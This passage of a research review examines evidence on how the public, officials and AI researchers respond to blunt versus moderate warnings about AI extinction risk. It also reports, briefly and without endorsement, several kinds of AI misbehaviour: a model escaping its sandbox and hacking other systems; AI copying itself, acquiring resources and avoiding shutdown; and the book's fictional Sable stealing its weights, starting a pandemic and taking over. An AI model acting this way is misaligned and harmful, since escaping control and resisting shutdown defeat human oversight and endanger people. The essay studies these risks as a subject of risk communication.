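- People are good at spotting dishonesty, and arguments that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong.
- Officials respond better to frank conversation than to a safer topic such as deepfakes.
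- Solutions to deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism won't stop companies from building superhuman AI.
- There may be too little time to introduce people to the subject gradually.

Research on tone is relevant only to parts of the first two reasons. An advocate who talks about deepfakes instead of extinction has changed the conclusion as well as the tone.

The two sides have drawn opposite lessons from the governor's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose stronger rules. After the veto, one drafter, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly less controversial version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary business regulation, because people who expected everyone to die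 would ask for more than annual reports. He concedes that the evidence didn't favour either view.

They may disagree less about tone. In a footnote to the MIRI essay, Soares says "cowardice" refers to what people say, not how they say it, and accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. An advocate could therefore follow much of both sides' advice by calmly stating that AI might cause human extinction, giving a probability range, and recommending a specific law.

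The experiments partly support the moderates. Alarm and scorn seem to make a message less credible, but there is much less evidence that they make it less persuasive. None of these experiments focused on officials or AI researchers, the audiences moderates most want to keep. Officials may care more about a writer's reputation than other readers do, because they have to defend their associations in public. Soares reports that some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it publicly, which suggests that blunt statements can discourage public support even from people they persuade.

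The case for bluntness depends mainly on anecdotes. Soares describes a dinner at which the boldest concern other guests raised was that AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. An elected official replied that he worried more about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to comment on their book, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment. Nobody asked a similar group to read a milder version of the book, so the praise can't show that bluntness worked better.

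There is some evidence that audiences will listen to open discussion of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent at a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. But people who attend such an event are probably more interested in the subject than most, and the study did not compare the talk with a more cautious one.

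Soares's claim that people can often tell when someone is being "fishy" is plausible, but Soares cites no test of it in either essay. Roniger's results are weak evidence against the idea that frightening statements earn trust, although an article can be fearful without being frank.

Soares also thinks that listeners take a concern less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of it. The experiments on vague uncertainty are consistent with this, but they tested written statistics, not a speaker's manner. A reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong distinguishes between sounding confident and putting pressure on the listener. Saying "We can all agree that this is a threat" puts pressure on listeners by assuming they agree. A speaker can sound confident and still leave them free to disagree by saying "I think this could kill everyone, and here is why."

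## How does the public respond to these arguments?

Most people who read a short argument that AI could cause a catastrophe don't change their estimate of the risk. Of those who do, some raise it and others lower it. How compelling readers find an argument poorly predicts whether it changes their estimate. Researchers have mostly compared arguments that differ in content, not style, but their results show that an argument's apparent success depends heavily on what researchers ask readers.

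### Eleven short arguments

The most direct evidence comes from four polls of about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of them in the main poll. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. Ten of the arguments were real. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents them as short lists of premises in much the same style. One is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. Another is that AI will speed up the invention of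 other dangerous technologies and put them in more people's hands.

In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate of the risk, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. In a group of 500, about 100 people would have raised their estimate and 75 would have lowered it. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

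People who don't change their minds may still have considered the argument. Estimates in the polls averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11 per cent, so many participants already took the danger seriously and may have heard the argument before. Many people also keep their views after longer exposure, as 61 per cent of the Harvard audience did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

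The eleventh argument was a control. The researchers introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

AI Impacts treats this result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A more charitable explanation is that participants rated how believable the claim was, since the question didn't ask how well it supported the conclusion. It is easy to believe that AI will make a lot of music, so participants could find the text compelling and still see that it gave them little reason to fear extinction.

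The exact ranking doesn't deserve much weight. Every argument had an average rating between 2 and 3, and if the 500 people were spread evenly, only about 45 read each one. A few different answers could have moved the control several places. But the control had no bearing on the conclusion, so it should have come clearly last, and it didn't. This is a serious problem for using such ratings to measure the quality of an argument, or to find out whether plain wording helps readers judge it.

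Some individual answers were just as puzzling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the danger from 26 per cent to zero.

Estimates rose most in response to arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as powerful people choosing a future that others would hate, or events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI systems as new agents with their own goals came next. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates often rely on it in public. A reader commenting on the post gave a plausible reason. The argument mentioned a figure of 5 per cent, and people who started with a higher number may have moved down towards it.

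### Counterarguments and answer buttons

In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments listed below it. For example, the argument about humans dominating other animals came with objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. Of 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it also said they found the argument fairly compelling.

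AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from two later polls, and estimates rose overall. The counterarguments most likely caused the difference, though the researchers compared separate polls and didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. Participants in the first poll may have rated the argument by itself but based their second estimate on everything they had read.

This complicates the advice to sound balanced, because a writer who adds an objection to seem fair also gives readers a reason to disagree. A balanced version of an article therefore differs from a one-sided version in substance as well as tone. The list also left the objections unanswered, and another reader suggested following each with a reply, which might bring the estimates back up.

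The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People who used sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. The buttons included "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. An experiment on style that measured belief with a slider could therefore record many apparent changes of mind that were only due to imprecise slider placement.

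### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Apart from a control group, which read no headlines, each participant read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

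Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content. The study therefore does not test the effect of style, which would require varying the style while keeping the content the same.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer reliable after a correction for the large number of tests.

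Reading about AI catastrophe didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely, at least immediately after reading. They can't show whether years of news coverage about extinction would draw attention away from other problems.

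Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe. Announcing the paper, Hoes wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, accepts the finding but objects to that label. Nothing in the paper Hoes announced suggests that participants regarded the danger as science fiction.

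The question about capability was ambiguous because it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone might be sure that AI could cause a catastrophe but also sure that it won't. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix likelihood with impact, and they added separate questions about each.

### A contest between topics

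Messages about AI catastrophe do badly when people have to choose between them and messages about other AI worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

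This method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. It also makes every score relative. The three messages about extinction could come last even if they all worried people, as long as messages about jobs and children worried them more.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. But the task measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they changed anyone's beliefs, and participants had no chance to sign anything. Focus groups also suggested caution about the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

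Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They believe extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. However, before reporting the test, the paper argues at length that warnings of extinction put people off. Its conclusion that the theme is ineffective also goes further than a ranking can support.

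The study compared topics using messages of similar length, so it can't show whether a better-written warning about extinction would have done well. One result suggests that wording matters. One of the mental health messages was a very short story in which AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did badly enough to lower the average for the whole theme. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often. But the story also made a different claim from the other two mental health messages, so people may have been put off by its content rather than its wording.

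Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, so the prospect of mass death doesn't seem to be enough to make a message fail. People may find it easier to imagine humans using AI to kill than AI killing by itself. The AI Impacts polls are consistent with this, since arguments about dangerous tools and powerful people raised estimates more than arguments about AI systems with their own goals. Similarly, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. A writer who makes an article more accessible by replacing a scheming AI with a terrorist who uses AI may well persuade more people, but will have changed the argument.

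Focus groups give a hint of what makes the danger seem more real. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't.

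The second script replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked other systems. Engagious reports that this had a sizeable effect and that participants no longer dismissed catastrophe as implausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident before.

This is weak evidence about the public as a whole. The summary gives no sample sizes or scores, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, the new version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and the complaint that AI made people dumber became a complaint that it was "dehumanizing". If the incident did make the difference, it did so through substance, by giving people new evidence. The company also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about miraculous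 gains in health, food production and the economy.

### Why people rejected a statement about extinction

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the world should prioritise preventing human extinction by AI alongside threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers, then sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed into categories. Some people's answers fit more than one category and some fit none.

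| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change will make us extinct much sooner |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that misuse AI are a bigger danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace the technology |
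| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | It has no emotions, so no reason to take over |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people watch too many films |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Moss and Sleegers didn't count these objections separately, so the share of people who raised them is unknown. It is probably well below 36 per cent, because others in the group brought up climate change or said only that there were more pressing issues.

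Some of these objections may come from the word "alongside". Moss and Sleegers point out that readers could take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it is roughly the same kind of problem, or only that it deserves some place on the list. Someone who rejects the first claim might accept the last. A clearer sentence might win that person over without any new argument, though it would do so by clarifying which claim the signatories were making.

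The word "extinction" raises a similar problem. Some people rejected the idea of extinction but thought AI could do serious harm in other ways and needed careful monitoring. They would probably agree with the argument if "severe harm" replaced "extinction". But that is a weaker conclusion, so their agreement wouldn't show that the original argument had become more persuasive.

Most of the other objections have little to do with wording. People who think humans will always control AI, or that a machine without emotions has no reason to seek power, disagree with a premise. Those who wrote that AI wasn't a threat yet often seemed to think this settled the matter. They may have assumed there would be time to act later, a substantive claim that the statement didn't address. The answers date from 2023, when it was easier to argue that AI was too simple to be dangerous.

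Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, which is some comfort to writers who worry that the subject sounds like a film plot. However, Moss and Sleegers warn that the reasons people gave may be rationalisations. Someone who dismissed the statement because it sounded silly might well have written that climate change was more important.

### Compelling, worrying, likely or urgent?

Public concern about AI catastrophe looks very different depending on the poll question. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two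 most important issues.

These answers are consistent, since a person who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction has good reason to be concerned without thinking it likely. The last two figures are harder to reconcile. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did rank AI that high. Most of the few voters who ranked AI in their top two must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs.

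In a comment on the Rethink Priorities study, Moss criticises polls that ask how worried people are and then report the answers as beliefs. Feelings and beliefs can change separately, and support for a policy can be separate from both. In the first round of dial tests, for example, participants supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Asking people whether their views have changed can give a different result from measuring the change. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot in which 79 per cent of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. In the main AI Impacts poll, where people estimated the risk before and after reading, only 20 per cent raised their estimate. The two groups read different texts, but the difference in questions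 probably explains much of the gap. People who have just read a warning may say it made them more concerned out of politeness, or because it brought the subject to mind, even if they do not think catastrophe is any more likely than they did before.

The same material can produce different results on questions about closely related beliefs. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet clearly lowered participants' opinions of AI's effect on society, but the evidence on whether it changed their fears of losing control was inconclusive.

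Opinion also changes between studies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. A text that moved a mixed group of Americans in 2023 might have less effect on liberals now, because many are already concerned.

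A study of style therefore has to specify which response it measured. If plain wording made an argument more "compelling", readers might have found it more believable, more frightening or just more pleasant to read, without changing their estimate of the danger. A study can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong response. A researcher who measured only credibility would conclude that Roniger's fearful article had failed, even though it raised readers' perception of the risk.

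## How do AI researchers respond to these arguments?

AI researchers often criticize arguments for AI catastrophe as philosophical, speculative or alarmist. They seem to object mainly to the kind of evidence the arguments rely on and to particular premises, especially the claim that AI systems will seek power, even though their criticisms sound like complaints about style. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody seems to have given researchers the same argument in different styles.

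### Eight introductions to AI risk

The best-known attempt to find out what researchers like to read is a small pilot, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Gates and Burns chose authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences, and about 28 of them went through eight short texts and talks about AI risk. They rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was on seven-point scales.

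A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first overall, followed by a talk by Gates about how AI researchers see the risk and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to researchers who work on language. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked second to last, and a talk by Carlsmith on the argument from power-seeking ranked last. Gates and Burns thought highly of the bottom two, as did many people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk.

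In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction, and they wanted authors to be "realistic" rather than "speculative". Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written by and for people in their own field.

The study doesn't show that researchers would have liked Carlsmith's argument better in a technical style, because the texts differed in content as well as style. Readers of the study pointed out that the most popular texts were often the least direct about extinction. In his posts, Steinhardt mostly argues that AI systems behave in new ways as they grow, and barely argues for catastrophe. One reader remarked that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Gates's talk is a partial exception, because it discussed catastrophic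 risk throughout and still did well. But it reported interviews with about 100 AI researchers, so the audience heard its own objections taken seriously.

The design had other weaknesses. Everyone received the material in the same order, with Steinhardt before Carlsmith and Cotra, so earlier texts could have affected the ratings of later ones. The average scores for liking Steinhardt's posts and Gates's talk (5.7 and 5.4) were too close to show which the researchers preferred, given how few took part. Gates and Burns didn't measure whether the material changed the researchers' estimates of the risk.

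The researchers could see who had written each text, and they might have found the same argument more credible from a respected colleague than from a stranger. One reader proposed testing this by attributing Cotra's essay to a leading machine learning researcher. If its ratings rose, the author's status would explain part of the ranking. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money or the access to researchers to run the test. Status is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, since Gates is not an AI researcher either.

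### Which terms do experts know?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning. The 111 who took part, most of them academics, said how well they knew several technical terms, including four from AI safety research.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
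|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

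The paper's abstract misreports one of these results. It states that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63 per cent includes people who knew only the name.

Some experts accept much of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Experts don't know all the vocabulary of machine learning either, and 41 per cent had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or had only heard of them. A writer who uses "instrumental convergence" without explaining it will therefore confuse many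 AI researchers as well as the public.

### Does learning the terms make experts worry?

Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, clear explanations should make sceptics more concerned.

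The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read more about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. Or a third factor could explain both the worry and the vocabulary, most obviously a person's job. Safety researchers learn these terms at work, and many chose the work because they were worried. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They made up only 9 per cent of the sample, but a group that differs so much from the others could still produce much of a correlation this weak.

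A larger survey casts some doubt on the idea that exposure makes a big difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median was also 5 per cent among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, people can think about a subject without knowing the arguments. They also tend to answer in round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even when many of their members' estimates differ.

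To separate these explanations, someone would have to teach the ideas to a random half of a group of researchers and then compare the two halves.

### Four passages, no detectable difference

Field ran a small experiment of this general kind. Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- an influential warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
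- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* news article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as a comparison

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but neither the change nor the differences between passages were large enough to distinguish from chance. Field interprets this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews that a short text can't shift.

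The experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With two groups of that size, researchers have about a one in ten chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is typical for experiments on how to write a persuasive message. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading improves that chance, but probably not by enough. The results therefore suggest only that a very large effect is unlikely.

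The passages also differed in author, subject and argument, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of style. The experts found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but it didn't change their beliefs detectably more than the others did. The public's answers show a similar gap between how compelling people find an argument and whether it changes their estimates.

### Wording can sway researchers too

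There is better evidence that presentation affects how researchers answer a question. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked some how likely this was by certain years, and others by what year its likelihood would reach certain levels. Depending on the format, researchers gave it a 50 per cent chance of happening within either 34 or 17 years, though neither group had new evidence that would explain the difference.

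Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Researchers predicted a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but for every job the date was 2116, although a job is more or less a collection of tasks. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the word "job" may not explain the whole gap.

Answers about extinction were steadier, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent, but they may be inconsistent. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47 per cent of researchers put the chance above 10 per cent. When asked about the same outcomes resulting from people being unable to control AI, 51 per cent did. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But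 different researchers answered each question, and the gap is small enough to be chance.

### Eight weeks of argument

If unclear writing were the main obstacle, sceptics should become more concerned once someone explains the arguments clearly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe a project that came close to testing this. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and only two were experts in a relevant field, so the results are better evidence about skilled forecasters than about AI researchers.

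Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and had video calls with people from the other group. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did itself.

The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

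Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, depending on whether a particular event happens by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
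| Four peer-reviewed papers demonstrate instrumental convergence | 0.15% | 0.10% | 21% | 21% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2% | 23.8% |
| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.4% |

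A theoretical solution would greatly change the concerned group's view but not the median sceptic's. Sceptics would respond far more to some demonstrations. Evidence that AI could survive and spread outside a laboratory would raise their median estimate tenfold, although the median sceptic saw only a 1 per cent chance of such a finding by 2030. Published examples of instrumental convergence would hardly change their estimate. One participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce, and another objected that the forecast depended entirely on who decided what counted.

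Each group would also be influenced most by people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that people they trust had seen important new evidence. This makes the idea of swapping authors' names more interesting, since a sceptic might give the same text more weight if a superforecaster had signed it.

These were predictions about how participants would react, and people can be wrong about what would change their minds.

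### Has later evidence changed minds?

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the surveys by Grace and colleagues. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Evidence of rapid progress changed their views about AI's capabilities without making them more worried about catastrophe. This is reasonable, because the argument for catastrophe also needs premises about AI systems' goals and the pursuit of power.

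Surveys from 2026 don't settle whether more recent evidence has had a greater effect. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people died within a five-year period. The panel includes industry leaders and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer as 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

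Both figures are far above the sceptics' final figure of 0.12 per cent in 2023, but the comparison is misleading because most of those sceptics weren't AI experts and the new question covers disasters that most of humanity would survive. Nobody seems to have followed up with the original 22 participants.

Forecasters can expect serious AI accidents and still doubt that AI will end civilisation. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel saw a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts put the chance at 62 per cent.

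Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is even easier to misread because it counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030, but an expert could agree with that and still think human extinction very unlikely.

It isn't yet clear whether superforecasters or subject experts judge the arguments better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that the two groups made in 2022. On 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, they were about equally accurate overall.

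### The prose, the evidence or the claim?

Researchers accept some parts of the case for catastrophe much more readily than others. Grace and colleagues gave them a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 per cent considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Russell's argument supports Carlsmith's premise that it is hard to build AI systems with acceptable goals.

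The researchers had more doubts about the next premise, that advanced AI systems would seek power. The survey listed 11 traits that some of these systems might have by 2043, and "Take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median rating below an even chance. Prose style is unlikely to explain this, because the survey described the trait in five plain words. Thorstad's philosophical criticism is about the same premise.

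Many complaints that sound like criticism of style are also about evidence. One expert in Field's survey wrote of the assigned passage, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A calmer version would not supply the evidence. Two others objected that the author had simply extended a trend on a graph.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven raises a different objection to the survey by Grace and colleagues, that its speculation about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. Writers can easily respond by setting out the steps, but Carlsmith did that in his talk, and it still came last in the pilot. More steps won't satisfy a researcher who distrusts long chains of theoretical reasoning, as many of the sceptics in the 2023 project did.

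Vague wording is harder to classify. When asked for the sceptics' best points, a concerned participant in that project wrote that the arguments used "vague, ambiguous concepts" such as intelligence. To fix this, a writer has to decide what they mean by intelligence, not just find a plainer word, and a precise definition may make one of the premises easier to reject.

Presentation may matter most before researchers have considered the argument. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so an outsider's warning may get little attention however well it is written. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the survey's questions, and told Scientific American that many of them came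 from an "AI-doomer" perspective. But his objection was partly about substance, because to answer some of the questions, researchers had to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task.

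## What does the reception of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies show?

Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* often judged its prose and its argument differently. Some accepted much of the argument but disliked the writing, while others enjoyed the writing but were not persuaded. The reviews are useful because the reviewers gave their reasons. They can't show how much the style changed anyone's mind, since nobody read a version in a different style.

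### The argument and the authors' devices

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. As Kraus summarises the reasoning, developers "grow" AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers to predict how the system will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things. Those wants may be very strange, just as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and people would lose any conflict with it.

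The book's title states its conclusion, and the sentences that support it are often short and flat, such as "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Each chapter opens with a parable. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) retells one in which every species has a god competing for dominion, and the ape god baffles the others by announcing that it has already won because humans can think. Another describes alien birds that care how many stones are in a nest, to show how odd an AI system's values could seem to us. In a third, Aztecs wait confidently for Spanish invaders because they know nothing of guns. Three chapters then tell the story of Sable, an AI system that secretly steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

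### Why the authors chose to be blunt

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Soares is its president. In a communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for its tone:

- Many people at other organisations privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public, so there was room for a group that spoke candidly.
- Audiences are tired of ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
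- Only the full message could persuade governments to do something as drastic as halting the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky says that people have long avoided sounding alarmist and that some readers might be turned off, but that someone eventually "has to say what's actually happening". *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a post by a MIRI employee, describes the aim as sounding exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, without euphemisms or needlessly academic prose. By that standard, readers who think the danger is small will find the tone too alarmed, however skilful the writing.

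MIRI's reasons for its plan don't show that the plan works. MIRI expected that, in the short term, some people might take it less seriously or stop inviting it, and it admitted that it was probably making some mistakes. It also had trouble measuring which ways of reaching people were effective. Research on whether advocates should be moderate or blunt doesn't settle whether the plan works either.

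The same document describes a plan for a short, powerful book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. This plan helps explain why several reviewers thought parts of the argument were missing.

### What reviewers thought of the prose and the argument

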